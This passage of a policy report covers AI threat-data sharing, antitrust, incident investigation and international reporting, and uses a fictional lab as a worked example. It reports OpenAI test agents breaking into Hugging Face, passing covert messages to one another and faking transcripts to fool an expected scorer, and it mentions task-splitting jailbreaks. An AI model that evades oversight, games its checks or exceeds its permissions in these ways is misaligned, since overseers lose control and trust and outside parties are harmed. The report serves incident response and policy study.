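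Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) gives the most specific account of the exchange. It reported in April 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Sharing is fairly easy in this case because all three want the copying to stop and reporting it embarrasses none of them. It is harder when a jailbreak embarrasses the lab that reports it. The Forum's brief mention of jailbreak collections is the main public evidence that members share jailbreaks too.

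The agreement covers threats to models, so some misuse doesn't fit it well. If a gang uses a model to commit fraud, the agreement covers the case only to the extent that the gang manipulated the model. If each request looked ordinary and the model simply answered it, the case might not belong in any of the three categories.

### CISA's AI playbook

Labs have had instructions for sharing threat data with the US government since January 2025, when CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook is for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA programme in which companies, agencies and foreign governments plan their defences together. According to CISA, it explains how partners can voluntarily share information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, how the law protects that information, and what CISA does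 after receiving it.

A useful submission describes what happened, when the company noticed, which systems the attack affected and what the company has done so far. The sender can add a Traffic Light Protocol label to limit who sees it.

The main legal protection comes from the 2015 act and can depend on which channel a company uses to share data. Companies can send indicators to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) automatically, by web form or by email, according to DHS and the Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). The guidance notes that the act permits some sharing that it does not protect from lawsuits. A lab that sends an indicator straight to the White House task force should therefore check whether it would still be protected from lawsuits.

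The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) lists federal responses to an attack, including giving the victim technical help, finding other organisations with the same weakness, and assessing whether the attack could spread through an industry or region.

The playbook still appears to be in force, but it's hard to tell whether anyone uses it. No lab has publicly described using it for any of the 2026 incidents. It would have suited the Hugging Face breach, but not the visa applications, which weren't a cybersecurity incident. CISA called the playbook a "living document", yet no revised edition seems to have appeared in nearly two years. The JCDC is still part of current plans, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) suggests building on it to create a regular two-way exchange between labs and government.

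### Turning an internal finding into a shared record

In May 2027, analysts at Larkfield AI, the fictional lab whose agent changed real freight bookings, realise that a single group controls 23 of its customer accounts. The group has used Larkfield's model to write fraudulent emails to dental clinics and to produce a program that interferes with backups, presumably to demand a ransom. Larkfield closes the accounts. Its internal file contains the group's conversations, card numbers, a stolen patient list and the program.

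No outsider should get the whole file, but four audiences could act on parts of it. Other labs could look for the group among their own customers. CISA could compare the attack with others and help the clinics. The health-care industry's ISAC could tell its members what to block. The public could learn to recognise the fraud.

| Field | In Larkfield's file | In the shared record | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
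| Dates | Activity from 3 to 19 May | **Kept**, except that the public sees only the month | Everyone |
| Accounts | Names, email addresses and phone numbers for 23 accounts | **Generalised** to "23 linked accounts, opened over five days" | Other labs, CISA |
| Payments | Card numbers | **Generalised** to prepaid cards from one named issuer | Other labs, CISA |
| Servers | Three network addresses, with times | **Kept** | Other labs, CISA, ISAC |
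| Conversations | 1,400 messages | **Removed**, and replaced by one sentence about what the group wanted | Everyone |
| Malicious program | Working code | **Removed**, and replaced by a digital fingerprint | Other labs, CISA, ISAC |
| How the group fooled the model | The exact requests | **Generalised** to "split the task into harmless-looking parts" | Other labs, CISA |
| How Larkfield noticed | Detection rules and their thresholds | **Removed** | Nobody |
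| Intended victims | 40 named clinics | **Generalised** to "small dental clinics in one region" | CISA, ISAC. The public sees "dental clinics". |
| Patient list | 600 names | **Removed** | Nobody |
| Larkfield's model | Version and safeguards | **Removed** | Nobody |
| Confidence | High that one group ran the accounts, low about who it is | **Kept** | Other labs, CISA, ISAC |

A digital fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with a copy of the file will get the same string, so a clinic that receives the string can search its computers for a match. Nobody can rebuild the file from the string. The drawback is that a small change to the file gives it a completely different fingerprint.

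Larkfield calls the 40 clinics before it sends the record to anyone, because they need to act the same day and shouldn't first hear of an attack from their industry's newsletter. It calls the clinic whose patient list appeared in the conversations separately, because that clinic may have a legal duty to tell its patients. Larkfield gives CISA a clinic's name only if the clinic agrees. It keeps the customers' names and card numbers in case police come with a warrant.

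Another lab may want to check whether the same trick works on its own model, but the description "harmless-looking parts" is too vague for that. Larkfield could build a test that replaces the malicious program with a harmless task, and share the test with a named security contact at the other lab. The other lab would learn whether its safeguards detect a task split into parts, and it would receive nothing a criminal could use.

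The public version can be very short:

> In May, criminals used AI accounts to write fraudulent emails to dental clinics. If you get an unexpected invoice, phone the supplier on a number you already have. Keep one copy of your backups disconnected from your network.

Before an organization shares any version externally, someone who didn't work on the case should read it and try to work out what the analysts removed. The analysts are poor judges of whether a reader could do this because they already know what they removed.

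### What the 2015 act would protect

The act protects companies that share cyber threat indicators, but its drafters were thinking about attacks on computers, and much AI threat data concerns other kinds of harm. Under the U.S. Code, a cybersecurity threat is an action that may harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the information on it. To be protected, companies must also share for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting such a system or its information.

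| Data | Is it an indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server addresses and the program's fingerprint | Yes | They identify the tools of an attack on computers. |
| Wording of the fraudulent emails | Yes, if they trick staff into letting the attackers in | An email that only tricks a clinic into paying a false invoice is fraud, and may not count. |
| Pattern of accounts and payments | Probably, in Larkfield's case | The definition includes other attributes of a cybersecurity threat. The same pattern in a propaganda campaign wouldn't count. |
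| Jailbreak that makes an agent leak a company's files | Yes | It defeats a control that protects information. |
| Jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon | Probably not | The safeguard it defeats protects people, not a computer system. |
| Signs of distillation | Unclear | The copier may have broken only the lab's terms of service. |
| Capability warning | Mostly not | A new ability isn't an attack or a flaw. A particular software flaw that the model has found would count. |

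It is unclear whether distillation meets the definition, which excludes anything that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Someone who copies a model by paying for an account and asking ordinary questions may have done nothing worse than break those terms. The lab could argue that its contracts with businesses aren't consumer terms, or that copying a model harms the confidentiality of information on the lab's computers. It would have a much stronger case if the person had used stolen passwords.

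The act can cover some explanation as well as technical data. According to the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice, a description of how a system normally runs may count as an indicator if others need it to understand how the attack worked. A lab might therefore be able to include an account of what its agent usually does, if the attack can't be understood without it. The departments' guidance isn't legally binding, though, so a court could disagree.

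Sharing information outside the definition isn't automatically illegal, and other laws may protect it, but the lab can't count on the act's protections. The gap in those protections is widest for biological weapons, where a warning could matter most.

A lab can reduce the problem by splitting its record. Larkfield could send CISA the addresses and the fingerprint as indicators, and send other material separately once its lawyers have found another legal basis for sharing it. The act also treats each transmission as a separate instance of sharing, so if the ISAC forwards Larkfield's record to its members, it has to check for personal data itself, even though Larkfield already has.

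### Antitrust

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. If two labs receive Larkfield's record and each decides separately to close the extortion group's accounts, they face little antitrust risk. But if all three labs agree never to serve a company they suspect of distillation, the company could call this a boycott by competitors who want to keep it out of the market. The 2015 act's antitrust exemption might not protect the labs, because signs of distillation may not count as indicators under the act.

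In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for labs that share threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argued for a proposed bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass an exemption as part of a larger package.

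The labs have also asked for a much broader antitrust exemption that would let them slow down AI development together. The Trump administration dismissed this as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the White House task force, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions.

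Congress should consider legal protection for sharing threat data separately from protection for coordinated slowdowns. A lab can warn a competitor about a malicious file without mentioning prices, contracts or release dates, while an agreement to delay new models directly limits what customers can buy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether coordinated slowdowns need special protection, which is a reasonable question to debate. But if that debate delays the narrow bill on threat data, labs will keep consulting lawyers before they share a jailbreak.

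Even the narrow bill may not be necessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, and its members have shared information without the new exemption. Antitrust law doesn't stop all sharing, but nobody has measured how much sharing it discourages.

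### What governments can tell labs

Intelligence agencies could tell labs which servers a foreign spy service uses, what it wants to steal and how it recruits people inside companies. Labs have good reason to want this information. Gekker and colleagues mention North Korean operatives who got US technology jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. An ordinary background check covers criminal records and past jobs, so it may miss people like these.

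The 2015 act provides for sharing in this direction, and CISA publishes the procedures in *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government*. Classification can still slow the sharing. For example, if an agency learns a server's address from an intercepted message and six labs all block the server on the same morning, the spies may realise that someone is reading their messages and change how they communicate. The agency therefore has to decide whether the warning is worth the risk of losing its source. If it is, someone writes a version that hides where the information came from, and the officials responsible for the source approve it. An ally that supplied the message may have to agree as well. The spies may have moved to another server by the time the labs receive the warning.

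Security clearances avoid some of this delay, but they take time to get because investigators look into each applicant's background, including finances, foreign contacts and travel. The company also needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified material on its premises. US clearances are normally open only to citizens, which excludes many people who build AI models.

Alternatively, the agency could tell the lab what to look for but not why, for example by asking whether any customer had used a certain address in March. The lab could search quickly, but it couldn't judge how serious a match was or recognise a false alarm. A request to search customers' data could also raise the constitutional problem of a company acting as the government's agent.

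Larkfield could instead send an agency the fingerprint of the malicious program and ask whether it had seen the file before. A "yes" would reveal that the agency knew the program, but not how it knew. The lab would also learn that its report was worth sending, which may encourage it to send the next one.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center could help give labs unclassified information about how states target them. This is probably the most practical place to start, because a general description of how spies recruit lab employees is easier to release than an address attackers are currently using, and it stays useful longer. More than 20 leaders and experts contributed to their agenda, and they ranked information sharing second among its priorities for AI security. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs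 and was the contractor involved in Anthropic's break-ins.

### What removing detail costs

Suppose another lab has 10 million accounts and searches them for Larkfield's extortion group. If the record contains only prepaid cards and a week in May, the search might return 40,000 accounts. Adding the card issuer might cut this to 900, and adding the server addresses might cut it to 25. These figures are invented, but a real search would also return more accounts when the record is vaguer. With the vaguest record, the lab would have to ignore the warning or examine thousands of innocent customers, so removing details to protect 23 suspects could invade far more people's privacy.

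Removing detail also takes time. Gekker and colleagues note that a vulnerability in an AI system may stop mattering within months because models change quickly. A server address can go out of date much sooner. Larkfield should send the addresses within hours, since they need almost no editing, and take a week to prepare the description of the tactic if necessary.

Details that are harmless on their own can also become sensitive when combined. The ISAC's version of the record names a region and a type of clinic. If a local newspaper reports that a dentist there closed for three days in May, anyone who reads both can identify a victim that Larkfield meant to protect. For the same reason, US classification rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts don't.

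Even the number 23 could help the criminals. If they had opened 31 accounts and saw a leaked copy of the record, they would learn that Larkfield had missed eight. "More than 20" would be nearly as useful to other labs and would reveal much less.

Checking each record on its own can't catch all of this. Larkfield would need to keep every version it had released and compare each new one with them, as an attacker would. The problem is bigger for the exchange that stores the records, because a single jailbreak may matter little, but jailbreaks from several labs would together make a toolkit for attacking all of their models. Gekker and colleagues therefore want the operators of an exchange to protect it as a high-value target.

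Some findings cannot be written up in a way that is both safe and useful. If a biologist can recognise a threat only from the detail that makes it dangerous, the lab should explain the finding in person to an official with the right clearance and keep it out of the exchange.

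## Investigating incidents and passing on the lessons

Other labs can use a warning to search their own records, but to prevent the same failure they also need an investigation that shows why it happened and whether the fix works. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work into stages. A lab collects evidence and shuts down the unwanted activity, strengthens its containment before restarting any agents, and informs the affected organisations, the government and the public.

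### From evidence to a tested fix

A lab should save the evidence of an incident before making repairs, because repairs can destroy it. Larkfield AI, the fictional lab whose agent changed real freight bookings, should copy the agent's files and memory before deleting the machine it ran on. It should also switch off any automatic deletion of logs and keep the exact version of the model, since a newer one might behave differently.

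Before the Hugging Face breach, a repair at OpenAI erased evidence. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The next day they switched to a fresh copy, a sensible way to remove an intruder. But the switch also wiped the messages that agents had been leaving for one another there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of METR's investigation. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

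The next job is to build a timeline from the logs of every system the agent touched and from its transcript, which records its reasoning and actions. Larkfield would need the freight company's logs too, because they might show 19 changed bookings where the transcript shows 14.

Finding one cause of an incident isn't enough. Larkfield's agent got into the freight system with a password from a public web page, and changing the password closes that route. Investigators still need to find out why the agent left the simulated site and why nobody at Larkfield noticed for a day and a half.

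OpenAI's July repair had this weakness. The company dealt with the flaw that had made agents administrators of Artifactory, but agents could still leave messages there using only the permissions they needed to install software. The first agents in METR's data started on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours some were passing messages through Artifactory again.

A lab can check a fix by trying to repeat the failure. The agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, and using AI systems only where a stray action can't harm anything critical. OpenAI could have given a few dozen agents the same tasks in a sealed copy of the new set-up and watched for messages. This is easier to see in hindsight, because its incident leaders hadn't yet realized that the agents were communicating.

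### The records an investigator needs

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists the minimum records a company should keep: the prompts people give a model, its outputs, the commands it sends to other software, its searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. For its own tests, a lab should also record the model version and test settings.

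Much of this has to be ready before an incident. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to catalogue the accounts, keys and permissions that their software uses. Saul says the teams that respond well did this kind of governance work before it was urgent.

The guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, which a lab can create by chaining the entries. Each new entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so if someone alters an old entry, the fingerprint stored in the next one no longer matches. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the lab also sends the latest one to an outsider, perhaps every hour. A rewritten log would not match the fingerprint the outsider holds.

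Chaining log entries doesn't help if an entry is false when the system first records it. OpenAI's agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different command ran. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". To catch this, an investigator needs a second record from a system the agent can't alter, such as the monitored gateway that the agencies want labs to route agents' network traffic through.

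How long a lab should keep its records depends on how long incidents go unnoticed. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip and at least 113 to find the first visa application. Deleting transcripts after 60 days would have erased the records of both, and deleting them after 90 days would have erased those of the visa application. Keeping test logs for a year would have covered every known delay in the 2026 cases with months to spare. Once a lab knows about an incident, it should keep the relevant records until any investigation or lawsuit has ended.

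Keeping logs for a year is harder to justify when they contain customers' private conversations. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends treating these logs as archives of sensitive data rather than giving up logging. A lab could also delete the text early and keep only the times, the account and the commands the model sent. NIST may offer firmer advice later, as it lists evidence collection among its areas for future work.

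### Linking an action to an agent and its operator

Attribution means working out which agent took an action and who was running it. Inside a lab, the simplest method is to give each agent its own identity and passwords, so that every log entry points to one agent. If hundreds of agents share a password, the logs record them all as the same user. METR's investigators had to search transcripts to find out which agents had written which messages, and the agents had chosen their own names, such as PHASEONE10841.

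The operator could attach a signed label to everything its agents send outside the lab. The label would name the company and carry a reference number that only the company could link to a particular test or customer.

Labels like this are better for tracing stray form submissions than break-ins. They could have revealed the source of the Philadelphia tip, but would have been much less useful in the Hugging Face breach. In that breach, agents sent some of their traffic through a hijacked machine that another company had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, so a label from OpenAI's gateway might never have reached Hugging Face. Operators also have a reason to leave labels off unless a law requires them, because websites might use them to block agents altogether.

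### METR's six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Its agreement with OpenAI set seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
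- what they did, and in what order
- what reasoning lay behind it
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the hacking test itself contributed, a question OpenAI added

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but couldn't search the company's systems themselves.

The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. OpenAI had at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set. To check how much of the board's activity this set covered, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each one. They estimated that the agents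 in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity.

Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, because most were extremely long. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was itself under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The analysis agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. One failed to make clear that an agent in the attack had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the analysis agents had lied deliberately, but weren't confident that they would have caught it. Investigators who can choose which model to use would do better to use another company's.

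About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. A few agents assigned tasks to the others. Some ran experiments to help the group, even though this was likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked commands, and all those the investigators found were small, obvious trials.

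### What METR added and what it couldn't answer

OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. METR's most useful conclusion was that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

The agents' task was to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string. They had worked out how to calculate the string without exploiting anything, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face for clues about how to fool this check, and they practised faking transcripts to get past it. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so they could have passed just by submitting the string.

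The correction changes what a lab should fix. Hiding the answers better would have done little to prevent the cheating, because the agents already had them. Removing impossible tasks might have helped much more. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these programs.

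METR's agreement didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The investigators could only examine events up to 13 July, before agents got further into OpenAI's own systems.

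The investigators also couldn't answer some questions that the agreement did cover. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and the investigators don't know why. They couldn't question the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That is an understandable precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevents anyone from rerunning the events to test an explanation.

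OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. It allowed thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100, so the public version paraphrases some of the others. METR was allowed to state that OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions that were important to its conclusions. The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their findings, and their openness about this pressure is to their credit, but investigators will face it for as long as they need a company's invitation.

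### What GovAI and OpenAI propose

GovAI concluded in September that the voluntary investigations had produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. It wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and to specify which data developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable attribution of agents' actions. After an investigation, developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, someone would check that they had made the changes, and other labs would learn the lessons. According to GovAI, the EU's rules don't currently require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

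The follow-up may be the cheapest of these proposals, and OpenAI's experience in July supports it. If an outsider had asked on 7 July how the company knew that agents could no longer communicate, the company might have delayed the restart. For compulsory investigations, it is hard to define "sufficiently serious". The body that receives the report should decide, because a lab could avoid an investigation by calling an incident minor.

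OpenAI's own proposals are broader and focus less on investigations. Its blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, draws on the company's inquiries into the Hugging Face breach and other misaligned behaviour. It argues that the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards, and that labs should use the lessons of such incidents to improve alignment, monitoring, security and incident response. Under the proposals, governments would require everyone involved, from developers and hosting services to business and individual users, to secure the systems they control.

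OpenAI had already asked Congress in September for common rules on independent assessment and incident reporting. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the company also wanted mandatory monitoring for misalignment and prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Such a notice rule might have required OpenAI to report on 5 July, when it found agents in control of Artifactory, about six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Industry-wide rules would also benefit OpenAI commercially, because its competitors would bear the same costs.

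### Who should investigate

| | The company's own staff | Outsiders the company invites or hires | A public investigator with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low. They may have to criticise their managers or their own work. | Moderate. They reach their own conclusions, but the company can limit the questions and edit the report. | High, if politicians can't easily replace its leaders or cut its budget |
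| Speed | They can start within minutes. | METR started nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, and published four weeks later. | Probably the slowest to finish, though it could issue urgent warnings early |
| Access | Everything the company has | Whatever the agreement allows | Whatever the law allows, including records the company would prefer to withhold |

The company has to start the investigation, because only its staff can stop the agents and save the logs in time. It can also arrange outside help in advance, and the agencies recommend partnering with independent auditors and evaluators. A contract signed before an incident could let the investigators choose the questions and the dates, and could limit redactions to trade secrets, personal data and dangerous details. METR, by contrast, had to agree on its terms while OpenAI was still investigating a publicized breach.

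According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work. This would be a clear improvement, but a company with something to hide could still choose a friendly reviewer or none at all.

Only a public investigator could deal with that company. It would need staff who can interpret agents' transcripts, and a lot of computing power. The model use that OpenAI gave METR for six days' work would have cost about 4% of CAISSI's annual budget. A public body could save money by hiring groups like METR for each case and using its own legal powers to get them the data. Official inquiries would make sense for only a few serious incidents a year, because they are slow and would teach little about minor ones, such as a stray web form.

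### Measuring whether the system works

The obvious measures are how long labs take to notice incidents and how long they then take to tell anyone. Both should fall over time, but detection time can be misleading. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts in July, it found a break-in from April, which would have made its average detection time look worse just as its monitoring improved. Grouping incidents by the month they happened partly corrects for this, though the latest months will always look too good because the incidents that take longest to detect haven't been found yet.

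Another measure is the share of incidents that outsiders find first. The 2026 cases described earlier come to 14 if the 20 visa applications count as one incident. Outsiders found at most two of them first, the Hugging Face breach and the posts on the German wiki, and OpenAI may already have known about the posts. A low share is a good sign only if outsiders have a real chance of noticing incidents, and most of the organisations affected in 2026 had very little chance of doing so.

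Repeat failures suggest that an organisation hasn't learned. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and investigators have since found similar boards in incidents with other companies' agents. An AI incident body could list known causes like this one and record how often each recurs after a lab reports fixing it.

It could also check whether fixes spread. After METR's report, for example, it could have asked each of the other labs whether its agents could leave messages in a shared package store, how the lab had tested this and what it had changed. The report would have been useful if, say, five labs had tested and two had found the same hole, but not if many people had read it and no lab had tested.

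### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports is the easiest figure to collect, but it is easy to misread. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the count rises with how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, how much people use the systems, and how likely someone is to notice and report an incident.

Suppose a country introduces a reporting system, and its labs improve their monitoring over the following year. These figures are invented:

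| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks agents carry out | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 20 | 15 |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 300 |
| Share the labs notice | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those they report | 50% | 80% |
| Reports | 10 | 120 |

Agents did twice as many tasks, and each task became a quarter less likely to go wrong, so the number of incidents rose by half. A journalist would see reports rise twelvefold. Even divided by the number of tasks, reports rose from one per million in the first year to six in the second, so the agents still seem to be getting more dangerous.

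Officials can't count a lab's incidents directly, but they could estimate the number by having an auditor plant harmless fake incidents in the lab's logs and count how many its monitors catch. The auditor could then compare the lab's internal list of incidents with the reports it sent. If the monitors caught half the fakes and the lab reported 80% of its list, 120 reports would suggest 150 detected incidents and about 300 in total. The estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than fake ones, which seems likely when agents fake their transcripts.

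Self-driving cars show how useful better data can be. California requires companies testing them to report collisions, and has records of how many miles the cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these official reports with 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which came from 565 media reports. The average incident took 170 days to appear in the database. They found that statistical models couldn't reliably estimate the level of risk from the media reports, but experts who combined the models with their own knowledge could still judge what stage a problem had reached, such as whether it was rare or spreading quickly.

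Agents have no obvious equivalent of a mile. One task might be filling in a form, while another might be attacking a simulated network for three days, which offers many more chances for something to go wrong. Hours of agent activity would be a fairer basis for comparison, ideally with separate figures for agents that can reach the internet. Labs already need this information to bill customers and plan their computing, so they could report it with little extra work, although some will consider it a trade secret. OpenAI removed some figures about the scale of its tests from METR's report for that reason.

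## Sharing incident warnings between countries

METR published its findings about OpenAI's agents, so a lab in Beijing or Paris can check whether its own agents could pass messages the same way. But most incident reports go to one government in confidence, and few are shared with other countries.

### Why a report matters abroad

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models, but people everywhere bear the risks. If a model tends to hide its mistakes from supervisors, it probably does so in Brazil as well as in California. A Brazilian regulator can't inspect the training or the internal tests, so it depends on the lab or the lab's government for a warning.

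Warnings matter even more for models whose weights anyone can download. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described some Chinese models as 80 or 90% as powerful as American ones but without guardrails (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). A lab can close the account of someone who misuses its service, but it can't recall a model that people have already copied, and it may not know who has it.

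Evidence of an incident can also turn up outside the country it affects. Bessent mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. In a case like that, an American company may know about the leak before the data's Chinese owner does.

### What stops a report at the border

Reporting laws usually specify who may read a report, and they rarely include foreign officials. Under California's SB 53, the state's emergency office may pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention other countries. The EU's AI Act lets authorities share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality agreement. Sharing a classified warning requires approval from whoever supplied the intelligence.

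Trade secrets are harder to protect abroad. A lab may trust its own government with an account of a failure but object to sending it to a country promoting a competitor. Technical detail may also fall under export controls. China has proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to its export control list, partly because of the risk that AI could escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Chinese ministries say they want to allow normal international cooperation, but a Chinese lab's lawyers might want a licence before the lab sends a foreign agency a detailed account of how a model works.

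Some reports are never filed because definitions differ between jurisdictions. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. The EU's AI Office may therefore receive a report of a death when California receives none. The comparison also found no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. If an AI agent defrauded ten people in each of 30 countries, each authority might see only a minor local crime.

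### Rules in twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues studied "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but enough economic or political weight to influence how companies use frontier models. They count the EU as one. France and Canada were borderline because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but the researchers judged that both companies fell below California's computing threshold.

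The team read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft legislation, and separately recorded each provision on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. It also recorded where a country had no provision, to distinguish this from missing data. The figures are as of 30 July 2026.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. The study counted 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. These mostly use channels that governments built for other purposes, and they place duties more on companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, than on companies that build the models.

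Like separate ISACs, these channels can split up the evidence. If a bank and a hospital have trouble with the same model, the bank tells a financial regulator and the hospital tells the health ministry. The developer, which could connect the two cases, may not be required to report anything.

A reporting channel built for another purpose also tends to come with its own deadline. Since 2022, India has required companies to report many kinds of cyberattack within six hours, including attacks on AI systems. That rule may not cover an AI agent that misbehaves without an attacker, so the deadline can depend on which older law applies rather than on how urgent the incident is.

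For AI incidents more broadly, Indian government guidelines from November 2025 propose a national database meant for learning about harm, not for punishing whoever reports it. This resembles NASA's reporting system for pilots and should encourage candid reports. It might also make the reports easier to share with other governments, because they would be written to explain what went wrong rather than to support a penalty. But the six-hour rule still carries penalties, and a foreign lab with no duty to report to India can choose not to.

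The study is a working paper, and it covers what governments have written down, which may differ from what they do. A country with three provisions may never have received a report. A lab that wants to keep its customers in a country may also phone the government there about an incident even if that country has no provisions.

### Twenty-four countries compared

A programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published a second comparison in November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Researchers at two institutions in Beijing and the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution.

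The team assessed 24 countries on six dimensions and 22 narrower indicators, using only public information up to the end of August 2026. It looked for arrangements in areas such as law, institutions, testing, incident reporting and international cooperation that outsiders could verify. It excluded military AI.

Most of the countries did better at setting up institutions than at testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Exchanging risk information across borders and holding joint exercises were also among the clearest gaps.

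The low figure may partly reflect the method. The indicator combines incident reporting with near-miss sharing, so a country with a good reporting law but no exchange of near misses could score poorly. Confidential arrangements between allies also wouldn't appear in public documents. Qiao and colleagues warn against using the results to rank countries. Still, Schwab and colleagues, using a different sample and method, also found far more institutions than working duties.

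### The OECD's format and a minimum record

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has done the most visible work on a common format. It published definitions of AI incidents and hazards in 2024. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published in February 2025, sets out 29 criteria covering matters such as the harm, the people affected and the system involved. Countries can use the same criteria while keeping their own laws. The OECD also runs a public monitor of incidents, but it relies on news coverage and so misses incidents that journalists don't report.

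China isn't an OECD member, yet the definition in Qiao and colleagues' report is very close to the OECD's. Both list much the same kinds of harm as the EU's AI Act. An agreement covering incidents that have caused harm therefore looks achievable. Most of the 2026 incidents would still fall outside it or be hard to classify, because they did little or no harm.

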